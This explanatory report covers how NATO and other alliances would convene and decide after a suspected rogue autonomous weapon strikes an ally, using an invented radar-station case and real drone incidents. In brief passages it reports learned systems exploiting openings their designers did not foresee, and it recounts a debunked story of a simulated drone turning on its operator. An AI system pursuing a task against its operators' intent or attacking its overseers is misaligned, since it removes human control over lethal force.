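# How NATO and other alliances respond to a suspected rogue autonomous weapon

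## What a suspected rogue autonomous system is

A suspected rogue autonomous system is an armed machine that appears to have acted outside its operators' orders, though nobody yet knows whether it did. If it harms a member of a military alliance, the response is partly up to the alliance's governing council. In NATO, this is the North Atlantic Council, where each of the 32 North American and European member states has a seat and must consent to every decision. There is no public record of an alliance council meeting over a confirmed loss of control of an autonomous weapon. Councils have met over stray drones and missiles, and those cases, along with law, proposals and wargames, are the closest guide to how one would respond.

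An invented example, the radar station case, illustrates the problem. A state that borders a NATO member is holding a military exercise. One of its armed uncrewed aircraft crosses the border, does not respond to recall and hits a radar station in the NATO country, killing two people. Within an hour, the state that owns the aircraft announces that it has lost control of it.

The owner has admitted that the aircraft was its own, but almost everything else is in dispute. The ally's sensors can show where the aircraft flew and what it struck. They may well not show that anyone sent a recall order, so the ally could have only the word of the state whose aircraft has just killed two people.

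### Autonomy in weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as those that, once activated, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Engaging a target means using force against it. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses nearly the same wording. Its definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override but that need no further input to strike.

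The ICRC also explains that after a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile". The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC's definition does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is, so it covers landmines as well as the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles, though the Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, is closely relevant to the radar station case because it detects and destroys radar emitters. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition.

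Most military drones are not autonomous in this sense. Many are flown remotely by a pilot on the ground, who also decides when to strike. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, most of these drones fall out of the sky or drift off course if jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the operator.

Other drones use autonomous software only for the last seconds of flight. The operator finds and marks a target, and the software stays locked on to it even if the radio link fails. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Both armies in Ukraine use it routinely, according to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. The ICRC likewise excludes from its definition of autonomous weapons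 those whose only autonomy is in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole class of target, such as every tank of a given model, is too broad. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and if they do, whether those targets still count as chosen by a person.

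An observer on the ground could not tell by looking at a drone whether it chose its own target. According to the Hindustan Times, a drone with last-mile autonomy and one that finds its own target can share the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in the software and in whether a person made the final decision. The newspaper's main example is a strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, in which a Russian drone with no radio link killed three civilians. Even the software may not settle the question. The American company Anduril builds a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet Just Security reports that in the field an operator has made the final decision on each target. In Libya, forces used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator, as a United Nations report highlighted in 2021. Some analysts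 concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this.

Specialists also disagree about how far the technology has spread. Just Security cites the Russian V2U, a drone that circles in search of a target, as a weapon that can reportedly complete an attack without an operator. CSIS says the V2U comes closest to full autonomy, but that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone.

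The official American wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version was public by early December. CSIS wants the new text to cover command software as well as drones and missiles. It argues that software which gathers sensor data and assigns targets to many machines can itself "select and engage", and so belongs within the definition. Including it would matter in an inquiry like the one after the radar station strike, because an aircraft might have followed its orders exactly while the error lay in the network that issued them.

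### Six explanations for the same event

The Pentagon's glossary has no entry for "rogue". Its nearest terms are "unintended engagement", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and "failure", meaning any actual or perceived loss of intended function. "Rogue" is useful shorthand for a machine that has acted outside its operators' orders, but the word also suggests a machine with purposes of its own. Of the six explanations below, only the one about learned systems comes close to describing such a machine. In all six cases, an ally across the border can see the same thing happen, with an aircraft crossing over, failing to turn back and exploding.

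The most ordinary explanation is a technical fault, such as a failed sensor, a broken part or an error in the code. In the radar station case, though, a fault would have to explain the border crossing, the failed recall and the hit on a military target. A bad navigation unit could explain the crossing and a dead radio could explain the failed recall, but an aircraft that was merely lost would be more likely to come down in a field than on a radar station. Investigators would therefore look for a single failure, perhaps in the computer that runs the mission, that could cause all three.

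Jamming or spoofing could make an aircraft with no fault fly the same track. Jamming blocks the radio or satellite signals a machine depends on, and spoofing feeds it false ones, so that it flies to the wrong place even though its navigation system is working properly. Armed forces practise both in exercises. The interference might come from the owner's own troops, a third country or even the ally whose radar station was hit. The Hindustan Times notes that a drone with no control link cannot have that link jammed, which is one reason armies want AI on board. Such a drone cannot receive a recall order either, so one that appears to ignore a recall may never have received it.

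An outsider may also have hijacked the aircraft, for instance through a cyber-attack or a component tampered with before delivery. The Pentagon's list of causes of failure includes enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. If the aircraft was hijacked, the owner's statement is true, but the strike was still deliberate, intended by someone working for a third government or for none.

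A machine can also work as designed on a bad instruction. Someone might type the wrong coordinates, draw the permitted area too wide or load a wartime mission file for an exercise. If the search area of a Harpy-type weapon were set wrongly, it could attack an allied radar that happened to be transmitting, because the radar would fit its target profile. It would be odd to describe this as a loss of control, since the design never gave anyone control over the choice of target after launch.

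Engineers train a learned system on examples or by trial and error instead of writing out every rule, and it may then pursue its task in a way they did not intend. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that such systems can find and exploit openings their designers did not foresee. The research it cites for this point concerns simulated agents playing hide-and-seek, so it supports the general possibility but is not evidence about any weapon in service. The US Department of Defense requires that testing of autonomous weapons include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and that its forces be able to disengage or deactivate AI-equipped systems that behave in unintended ways. It also requires a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area to break off or seek an operator's input. In the radar station case, an aircraft built and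 working to that standard should not have attacked a target across the border unless someone had set the area wrongly, but the neighbour is not obliged to follow an American standard.

Finally, the owner may have ordered the strike and lied about it. The Pentagon's long list of causes of failure omits this possibility because the department wrote the list for its own weapons and does not need to ask whether it is lying to itself. An allied council does have to ask whether the neighbour is lying. It is easy for the owner to claim within the hour that it lost control, and each real report of autonomous drones in combat makes that claim more believable.

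These explanations can combine. Jamming might push an aircraft into a fallback mode that contains a carelessly written instruction, and a government might honestly report a fault without knowing that one of its own officers had caused it.

### Two reports and the evidence behind them

The evidence behind reports of machines killing without human direction can vary greatly. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed human soldiers for the first time. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes him as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry speaking about a test two years earlier. By his account, related in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with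 instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The journal's later *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

The evidence for the deaths is thin. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist there was no connection to the drones and no video. AI Directory, a site that summarises AI news, adds that piloted drones later searched the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers, and that the team concluded the autonomous drones had killed them. Artillery or other drones on the front line could also have killed them, so this conclusion is a guess, though perhaps a good one. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only at the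 last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. However, a manufacturer also has some reason to keep quiet about a test of something those rules forbid. It seems likely that the test took place, but it remains unproved that it killed anyone.

Published accounts have been less careful than that. In June, Small Wars Journal wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, but in August it wrote "if confirmed". By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz presented the deaths of at least two combatants as fact.

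For an alliance, the missing video matters more than the argument over who was first, because without it the people who launched those drones could not see what happened next. If the neighbour in the radar station case had flown a similar drone, it would not know why the aircraft struck, and saying so truthfully would sound much like evasion.

The other report was discredited within days. It spread worldwide in 2023 and claimed that a US Air Force drone, in a simulation, had got around its training and killed its own operator. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) traced the story to remarks that a colonel had reportedly made. On 2 June, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that the service had run no such simulation and that the scenario was "a hypothetical thought experiment".

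The correction came quickly because the Air Force knew what tests it had run and had good reason to say so. An allied government would have no such source in the hours after the radar station strike. The neighbour would be best placed to correct a false first report, but its word would be in doubt.

### When the machine belongs to an ally

Under any of the six explanations, the aircraft could come from within the alliance. NATO is planning its own large network of drones and sensors, called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. It would extend along 3,500 kilometres of frontier with Russia and Belarus, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, published in August 2026. AI would help detect and track threats and control fleets of drones. A shared data system would connect the drones and sensors with satellites and member states' information systems.

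Drones in this network may hover, watch and report, but a human operator must make the final decision on any attack, including its target. Major Ben Schiff, the US Army officer who manages the data system, said that people decide what a drone does without necessarily flying it, "because we don't have a million pilots". This suggests that much of the flying would be automatic.

If NATO keeps to the rule, its drones are much less likely to select a target nobody approved. The rule gives much less protection against other dangers. A drone that waits for human permission can still break down or follow spoofed signals across a border, and an intruder who gained control of it could give the permission. An operator can also follow the rule and still approve a bad strike because the network supplied bad data. If one of these drones came down on a border post in Belarus, NATO governments would be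 the ones announcing that they had lost control and hoping that the other side believed them.

The United States, NATO's largest member, is also considering looser human control over its own weapons. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on targeting. Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that people initiate actions today, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a person is always involved in critical decisions. The official was describing the present, while the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future, so both accounts can be true. If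 an American system goes rogue, allies that plan to connect their drones to a common network will need to know whether a person was initiating its actions or only monitoring them.

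## How an alliance council is called into emergency session and decides

When an uncrewed aircraft crosses a NATO border, officers in an air operations centre have minutes to decide how to respond. The North Atlantic Council meets hours or days later, when the aircraft has already landed, crashed or hit something. Commanders therefore act at once, under authority that governments agreed beforehand, and the Council later judges what they did and decides what to do next. In the radar station case, the ambassadors would have had no say in whether anyone fired at the drone before it struck.

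### Air defence in the first minutes

According to NATO's policy on air and missile defence (NATO, 2025), allies have permanently assigned to NATO their national authority to defend against attack from the air. SACEUR, by tradition an American general or admiral, is responsible for that defence and delegates the daily work to Allied Air Command at Ramstein in Germany. The command directs three operations centres, in Spain, Germany and Norway, which monitor up to 30,000 air movements a day over Europe, according to NATO's account of its air defences, updated in October 2026. When something looks wrong, the centre for that region chooses which air base will send up fighters.

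Permission to open fire is a separate matter. RFE/RL (2025) reported in September that each state ultimately decided how to police its own airspace, usually with caution. On joint missions such as the Baltic air patrols, the Council set the rules of engagement (orders on when forces may shoot) and SACEUR carried them out. The same month, Defense One's *NATO members say they're confident, mostly coordinated* (2025) described allies as still working through issues of authority and rules of engagement.

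At a summit in Ankara in July 2026, allies agreed to turn the Baltic patrols into an air defence mission. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, from a small defence outlet, reports that SACEUR now holds the authority to engage a target, which passes through the operations centre at Uedem, Germany, to the pilot. It quotes Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, as saying no restrictions now keep the pilot "from pressing the button". NATO's page confirms the new mission and SACEUR's responsibility for it, but gives no such detail about permission to fire.

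The change matters because NATO designed its old patrols to deal with piloted aircraft. JAPCC's *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, describes air policing as a peacetime mission to identify and escort aircraft that are not hostile. Allied pilots first give a radio warning, then signal visually and escort the aircraft, and use force only as a last resort or in self-defence. An uncrewed aircraft may be unable to respond to any of this, whatever its owner intends, so commanders would have learned little about the drone heading for the radar station by giving the usual warnings. The new mission adds ground-based missiles and counter-drone weapons to the fighters, which gives commanders more ways to stop such a drone but no more evidence of why it came.

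On 20 November 2026, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, NATO authorised a Swedish pilot patrolling over Poland to shoot down a suspected cruise missile. The pilot did not fire because severe weather made it impossible to confirm the target, according to The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026). The Greek report Dnews' *ΝΑΤΟ* (2026) says Poland's operational commander gave this account to a Polish newspaper. The pilot had received permission in time to fire, while the Council met three days later.

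### From the alarm to the request

After the strike on the radar station, the ally's government would have to deal with two deaths, a gap in its radar cover and its own press before it wrote to NATO. In the meantime, it would phone the Secretary General, who chairs the Council and would want to know whether a request was coming, and SACEUR, who would want to know what help the ally needed. In November 2026, Poland's defence minister spoke to SACEUR two days before the Council met, according to UNN's *NATO convenes an extraordinary meeting on Poland's security*.

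The government could then invoke Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* reproduces: "The Parties will consult together whenever, in the opinion of any of them ..."

One ally's opinion that there is a threat is enough to invoke Article 4. The government does not have to prove who sent the drone, show that the strike was deliberate or call it an attack. It could make the request without having settled on any of the six explanations for what the drone did. The ally that asks does not have to be the one in danger, since the text covers a threat to "any of the Parties". A neighbouring ally could ask if the victim preferred to keep quiet.

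In return, the allies are obliged only to consult. The article sets no deadline and does not require them to agree, to act, or to wait before acting on their own. NATO describes consultation as anything from exchanging information, to telling allies what a government has done or is about to do, to seeking a common policy. The United States insisted on this freedom early. When the Council adopted a resolution on political consultation in 1954, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported it on the understanding that in a sudden emergency, acting mattered more than discussing.

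An ally can also ask for an urgent meeting without invoking Article 4, as Poland did in November 2026. Its deputy defence minister said the article was unnecessary because NATO was already taking measures on its eastern flank. Poland may also have been under some pressure not to invoke it. *Rapporteur*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a Brussels newsletter that cites anonymous sources, reports that the Secretary General's office had urged allies to hold back, fearing that frequent use would make the article meaningless. Another Russian summary of the newsletter, Nakanune.ru's *В НАТО недовольны постоянным задействованием статьи 4 устава альянса*, adds that invoking the article obliges NATO to offer a solution or make an official statement. The treaty contains no such obligation, but it is plausible that a formal request raises expectations and that officials would rather not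 raise them every time a drone strays.

### Meetings, consultations and Article 5 decisions

News reports often fail to distinguish between routine Council meetings, extraordinary ones, consultations under Article 4 and decisions under Article 5.

NATO's 32 ambassadors meet most weeks, according to CP24's *Explaining NATO's Article 4 after Estonia sought consultations over Russian airspace violation* (2025). At these regular meetings they can discuss a drone incident and issue a strong statement without any special procedure. The Brussels Times' *NATO condemns airspace breaches in Poland, Romania, vows action against Russia* describes a Wednesday meeting in August 2026 where they did this. An extraordinary meeting brings the same ambassadors together outside the normal schedule, which signals urgency but gives them no extra powers.

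Article 4 gives the allies a treaty basis for consultations in any kind of meeting. When Poland requested talks over Russian drones on 10 September 2025, the allies were already due to meet that day. AP's *NATO allies held Article 4 consultations after Russian drone incursion* (2025) places the consultations within that regular meeting, and diplomats quoted in NZ Herald's *Drones violated Poland's airspace 19 times, seven were found* said the allies had decided to hold it under Article 4. Formal consultations can take longer to arrange than an informal emergency meeting. After Syria shot down a Turkish jet on 22 June 2012, NATO's *North Atlantic Council to meet following Turkey's request for Article 4 consultations* (2012), published on the 24th, announced a meeting for the 26th.

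Under the more serious Article 5, the allies agree that one of them has suffered an armed attack and that they will treat it as an attack on all. Each then takes the action it thinks necessary, which may or may not include force. Bob Deen, an analyst at the Clingendael think tank in The Hague, warns in an AP report against seeing Article 4 as a stepping stone to Article 5. Allies can use either without the other. In 2001, the only time they have invoked Article 5, they skipped Article 4.

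### What happens in the room

Every ally keeps a permanent delegation at NATO headquarters in Brussels, so the ambassadors can meet within hours. They need instructions before they can speak for their governments, though, and those take longer. After the radar station strike, a government would want to consult its own intelligence service, its lawyers and probably a few other governments before sending any. Michel (2024), a former Pentagon director for NATO policy, notes that representatives cannot always give an authoritative national position at the meeting. Allies do most of the deciding beforehand, in committees, in talks between delegations and in their capitals. In a fast crisis, they have to do much of this by telephone.

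At the meeting, SACEUR or a deputy would brief the ambassadors on what the sensors recorded, what allied forces did and which forces are available. The affected ally would give its own account. In November 2026 Poland planned to explain how the missiles had crossed its border, seek a clear statement of solidarity and propose stronger air defences. The Military Committee, which represents the allies' chiefs of defence, is the Council's main source of military advice but, unlike SACEUR, commands no forces.

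The Council has four choices when it receives a warning, according to NATO's guide to its decision-making (NATO, 2011). It can drop the matter, or order closer monitoring and ask for more information. It can also consider diplomatic, political and precautionary steps, or start a full assessment of the crisis, in which committees prepare advice and SACEUR drafts a strategy. Military action would come several stages later, after the Council had ordered planning, approved a plan and given a separate order to carry it out. Under the guide, these stages can overlap. Even so, the first meeting about the radar station would most likely end with a request for more information and some precautions, since the allies would not yet know what they were responding to.

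The Secretary General, NATO's International Staff or any ally can also propose a text for the council to agree on, though in practice the staff do most of the drafting. Most of the difficulty lies in a few words. After the November meeting, NATO's spokesperson called the violations of Polish airspace dangerous and held Russia fully responsible, according to Enikos' *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026). Every government could accept that wording, whether it thought Russia had aimed at Poland or had been careless. A text about the radar station could likewise hold the neighbour responsible for its own aircraft and leave open whether it had lost control.

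The allies adopt the text by consensus, without a vote, and NATO applies the same rule in every committee below the Council. A government does not have to support a proposal, only refrain from objecting to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, although some accounts call this unanimity. Because there was no vote in 1999, Greece could let the air campaign over Kosovo go ahead without having to say yes or no. Michel recounts that polls showed 95 percent of the Greek public opposed intervention, and Greece took no part in the combat missions.

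When ambassadors lack instructions or need time, the chair can use the silence procedure. The Secretary General or a committee chair circulates the text with a deadline, and it passes unless an ally objects in writing before then. An ally that objects "breaks silence", and the text normally goes back to a committee. By tradition NATO does not publish the objector's name, though allies sometimes leak it. *To Protect the Pledge*, an essay in a Columbia University journal, presents the procedure as a way for doubtful governments to save face. In a case like the radar station's, the procedure is also risky because emergencies require short deadlines, and silence counts as consent even from a government that has not had time to check the facts.

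The public statement comes last, and much of it may describe actions already taken. The statement of 23 November reported that allied forces had reacted quickly and that SACEUR had authorised a surveillance aircraft to move forward and was considering further deployments. This fits Michel's expectation in 2024 that allies would let SACEUR move forces and raise their readiness while the Council kept the decision on using them.

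### What NATO keeps secret

The NATO Crisis Response System supports the meeting with a catalogue of prepared measures that the alliance can use as a crisis grows. Its public outline includes preventive options, crisis response measures and separate measures against surprise attack and aggression. *Experiences in the Application of NCRS Compatible National Crisis Response Measures' System* (Keszely, 2015) dates the system to September 2005, when it replaced the older Precautionary System. The NCRS manual recommends that allies build matching national systems. Hungary's took effect in 2011, after years of dispute. The individual measures, and the rules on who may trigger each, remain secret.

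A declassified paper from 23 October 1962, in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, gives some idea of how such rules can work (NATO, 1962). It described three stages of alert, called Simple, Reinforced and General. Senior commanders normally needed approval from governments, given through their representatives on the Council, to declare even a Simple Alert. The paper made an exception for "a sudden and acute emergency" in which there might be no time to ask. The present rules may be quite different, but the problem of consultation taking longer than an emergency allows dates back at least to 1962.

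The rules of engagement are also confidential, as is the threshold for collective defence. Secretary General Mark Rutte said in September 2026 that NATO would never reveal exactly what triggers Article 5 and might not announce some of its responses to lesser acts, according to Fakti.bg's *Рюте*, a Bulgarian report of an interview. This secrecy makes it harder for a hostile state to probe just below the limit. But if the neighbour in the radar station case really had lost control, it could not have known when allied forces would shoot or what it needed to tell them in time. The public also could not check afterwards whether the officers on duty had followed their orders.

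### How other bodies meet and decide

Other alliances and councils face the same choice between rules that are easy to invoke and rules that strongly obligate members. They differ most in how they make decisions once members meet.

| Body | Trigger | What members must do | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, Article 4 | Any ally believes that a member is under threat | Consult | Consensus of 32 |
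| EU mutual defence clause | Armed aggression on a member's territory | Give aid and assistance | No collective vote; each state chooses its aid |
| Proposed EU Emergency Security Protocol | Request by one member state | Convene to coordinate a response | Not settled |
| ANZUS (Australia, New Zealand, United States) | Any party believes that a member is under threat in the Pacific | Consult | No voting rule in the treaty |
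| Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), led by Russia | Threat to a member, or aggression against it | Consult at once; assist a victim of aggression that asks | Consensus |
| UN Security Council | Request by any of its members | Meet and consider the matter | Nine of 15 votes, and no veto on matters of substance |

The EU's mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, is worded more strongly than NATO's Article 5. It obliges members to help "by all the means in their power", while respecting the policies of neutral states. Its trigger is also higher, because the victim has to claim armed aggression, which is in dispute when a machine may have acted by accident. The clause creates no command or council. When France invoked it after the Paris attacks of November 2015, France arranged the help with each government separately.

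On 16 September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed something closer to NATO's Article 4. Any member state could trigger her Emergency Security Protocol over sabotage, a cyber-attack or a drone incursion, and all 27 would then convene. She said the aims were to coordinate a response, deter escalation and limit the damage (The Journal, *Ireland could trigger EU-wide emergency security talks over sabotage and drone attacks*, 2026). The protocol would not create an automatic duty of defence. In the same speech she questioned whether systems built on consensus and compromise still suited the times (Martin, *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*, 2026). She did not settle how the new body would make decisions.

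Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wants the protocol to go further than NATO's Article 4, on which it is modelled. Daily Sabah's *EU security protocol must complement NATO, not duplicate it* quotes her as calling Article 4 "just consultations" and saying that the EU would instead look at what members could do. By early December the protocol was still in preparation. UNN's *The European Union is preparing its own immediate response mechanism* (2026) lists sanctions, intelligence sharing, limits on the movement of Russian diplomats and fewer tourist visas among the responses under discussion. These measures suit a campaign of sabotage but would make little sense if a neighbour's aircraft had malfunctioned, so the protocol would still depend on somebody first establishing what had happened.

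The EU already has tools for this. EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026), a commentary from the EU's security institute, lists several, including sanctions, rapid response teams and a procedure for sharing information in a political crisis. The institute would rather see the EU combine these than add another layer. It wants the protocol tied to advance planning, a shared threat assessment and a graduated set of responses, and it asks who would prepare the options and who would choose between them. Rutte supports the idea but has warned against parallel military commands, which could slow decisions during an attack.

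ANZUS, signed in 1951, uses nearly the same words on consultation as NATO's Article 4, but it has no standing body of ambassadors like NATO's Council. It provides instead for a council of foreign ministers that can meet at any time. The United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986, so a request from New Zealand would carry less weight than the text implies.

The CSTO's consensus rule is a poor guide to how fast it acts. In January 2022 it agreed within about a day to send troops to Kazakhstan, whose president had asked for help against unrest and whose request Russia supported. When Armenia asked for help against Azerbaijan that September, the organisation sent a mission to study the situation. The rule was the same both times, and the responses differed because of what Russia, the strongest member, wanted.

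The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution but not the holding of a meeting, because that is a procedural matter. A permanent member whose own drone had destroyed the radar station therefore could not veto an emergency session, though it could block any decision there. The meeting might still be useful, because the drone's owner would have to give its account in front of the ally, and a false account would be on record when the wreckage was examined.

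### The argument over consensus

Critics of NATO's consensus rule worry less that decisions will be slow than that a member will deliberately block them. In the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel* (2024), the former officials Eric Edelman, David Manning and Franklin Miller imagine Russia sending several hundred soldiers without insignia to seize a city in an allied state. That state invokes Article 5, but one government with close ties to Moscow refuses to agree, so the rest have to organise a defence without NATO's command structure. Edelman, Manning and Miller want allies to adopt some form of majority voting for such cases.

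Objections from members have blocked the Council before. In February 2003 Türkiye asked NATO to plan its defence in case of an attack from Iraq, and Belgium, France and Germany objected. Belgium and Germany gave way after several days, and the allies moved the request to the Defence Planning Committee, on which France did not sit. That route is no longer available, as Michel's history makes clear. France rejoined the military structure in 2009 and NATO dissolved the committee the following year, so a similar objection today would have to be resolved in the Council itself.

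The consensus rule also limits what NATO attempts. AP's *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Rutte said there was "no consensus" for shooting down Russian drones and missiles over Ukraine before they reached allied territory. Several ministers supported Poland's request to study the idea. Because the rule blocks sound proposals as well as rash ones, whether the outcome seems prudent depends on what one thinks of the idea.

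A council that decides by consensus can commit itself politically within a day, faster than the rule's reputation suggests, but still need weeks to decide what the commitment involves. The North Atlantic Council invoked Article 5 within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly by making the decision conditional on proof that the attacks had come from abroad. NATO treats that proof as the point at which the article applied. The allies took until 4 October to agree on eight specific forms of help.

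Michel doubts that any replacement for consensus would work. One option would let the whole Council approve an operation and leave its management to the allies taking part, but the other allies might then resist paying for shared equipment. Another would let a qualified majority launch an operation when consensus failed. Some smaller allies would reject weighting votes by population, and the United States would want a guarantee that the other allies could never outvote it. Changing the rule would in any case require consensus.

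*Decision-making and leadership*, from the Estonian Atlantic Treaty Association (EATA), also defends consensus, arguing that it respects each member's sovereignty and commits every ally to carrying out what they have agreed. The second claim goes too far, as Greece's absence from the Kosovo missions shows. A better defence for cases like the radar station is that consensus lets any government with contrary evidence stop a mistake. If one ally's intelligence service had intercepted attempts to recall the drone, a majority eager to condemn the strike as deliberate could not outvote that ally.

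Requiring consensus is a limited defence against error. When a government objects, the other allies may not be able to tell whether it has better evidence or is protecting a friend, because a government with evidence may be unwilling to reveal how it got it. If all 32 allies rely on the same mistaken report, requiring consensus will not catch the mistake. It also does not prevent a pilot or missile crew from bringing down the wrong aircraft, because they act under permission the allies have already given and the Council learns of the mistake afterwards.

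## When allies have asked for emergency talks and when they have held back

Allies requested formal consultations under Article 4 twice in September 2025, first after Russian drones entered Poland and then after Russian jets entered Estonia. No ally had done so again by early December 2026, although a Russian drone had injured two people in Romania and four Russian cruise missiles had come down in Poland in the meantime. So the amount of harm an incident causes does not reliably predict whether a government will ask for formal talks.

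These cases are the best available record of how allies respond when a weapon or aircraft crosses a border for unknown reasons, although no government involved said it had lost control of an autonomous weapon.

### Poland, 10 September 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, while Russia attacked Ukraine with several hundred drones and missiles, some of the drones flew into Poland. Polish authorities counted 19 violations of their airspace, most of them by drones coming from Belarus, according to Belga's *Poland triggers NATO Article 4 as Rutte condemns Russia's "reckless" behaviour*. Allied aircraft shot down at least three. Fragments were found in several regions, and a house and a car in the village of Wyryki were damaged, but there were no casualties.

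The Council discussed Poland's request the same morning. The ambassadors knew that the drones were Russian and roughly how many had come, but not why. According to NATO's transcript of the press conference afterwards, a Reuters journalist asked Secretary General Mark Rutte whether the incident was a deliberate attack, a deliberate incursion or a mistake. Rutte replied that a full assessment was still under way, but that "whether it was intentionally or not, it is absolutely reckless".

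Rutte said the allies had also denounced Russia's behaviour as reckless. People can be reckless by ignoring an obvious danger, without wanting to hurt anyone, so the allies, who met within hours of the event, could condemn Russia before they agreed on what it had intended. Rutte also said that this was not an isolated incident. Repeated incidents make a freak accident less likely, but one would also expect them if Russia were simply careless.

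Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, had already called the incursion a provocation, saying that so many drones could not be a coincidence. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said there was no reason to claim that Poland was at war, but that it was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War.

Two days later, on 12 September, the UN Security Council held an emergency meeting at Poland's request. "We know that it was not a mistake," said the Polish representative, Marcin Bosacki, according to the United Nations' *Poland Airspace Breach Sparks Security Council Emergency Meeting as Allies Vow Defense*. The public argument that the incursion was deliberate rested largely on how many drones there were and how far they flew. Slovenia's delegate found it hard to imagine that so many drones had flown so deep into Poland unintentionally. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head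 of political affairs, said that several drones had never before flown so far into a neighbouring country. Numbers and distance are good evidence against a single faulty drone, but weaker evidence against jamming, which can push many drones off course at once.

Belarus's defence ministry said that Ukrainian counter-drone measures, apparently jamming or something similar, had deflected the Russian drones. Russia's defence ministry said it had not intended to hit anything in Poland and offered to hold consultations with its Polish counterpart. But at the meeting, the Russian representative said that the drones had a maximum range of 700 kilometres and could not have reached Poland. If that were true, the Belarusian explanation would be false, because no Russian drone could have strayed into Poland. Poland at least gained a public record of Russia and its ally contradicting each other.

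Like Rutte, the US representative avoided the question of intent. She said that violating an ally's airspace "intentionally or otherwise" showed immense disrespect for American efforts to end the war in Ukraine.

### Estonia, 19 to 23 September 2025

Nine days after the drones, three armed Russian MiG-31 fighters entered Estonian airspace without permission and stayed for 12 minutes. Swedish, Finnish and Italian aircraft intercepted the jets and escorted them out. Russia's defence ministry denied the violation, AP reported. Estonia invoked Article 4, and the Council met on Tuesday 23 September, four days after the flight.

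The ambassadors knew much more this time, including the type of aircraft, that the jets were armed and how long they had stayed. The jets also had crews who could read their instruments and respond to an escort, so the explanations that make a drone's behaviour ambiguous were harder to believe. Rutte told reporters that commanders had not needed to shoot because they had seen no immediate threat. According to NATO's transcript, he explained that commanders deciding whether to fire consider the intruder's intent, its weapons and the risk to forces, civilians and infrastructure.

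This meeting produced the strongest Council text of the cases described here. The allies condemned a "dangerous violation" and described it as part of a wider pattern of "increasingly irresponsible" Russian behaviour that included the drones over Poland and recent violations in five other countries. They held Russia fully responsible for these actions, which they said "are escalatory, risk miscalculation and endanger lives" and "must stop".

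Even so, they did not call the flight deliberate. Rutte said that they were still assessing that, but that an unintentional violation would be blatant incompetence, and "even if it is incompetence, we still have to defend ourselves". By the same reasoning, an owner's failure to control an autonomous weapon would be a reason for defensive measures, whatever the owner wanted. Allies could still disagree about how far those measures may go, and one might accept extra air patrols on this basis while rejecting anything meant as punishment.

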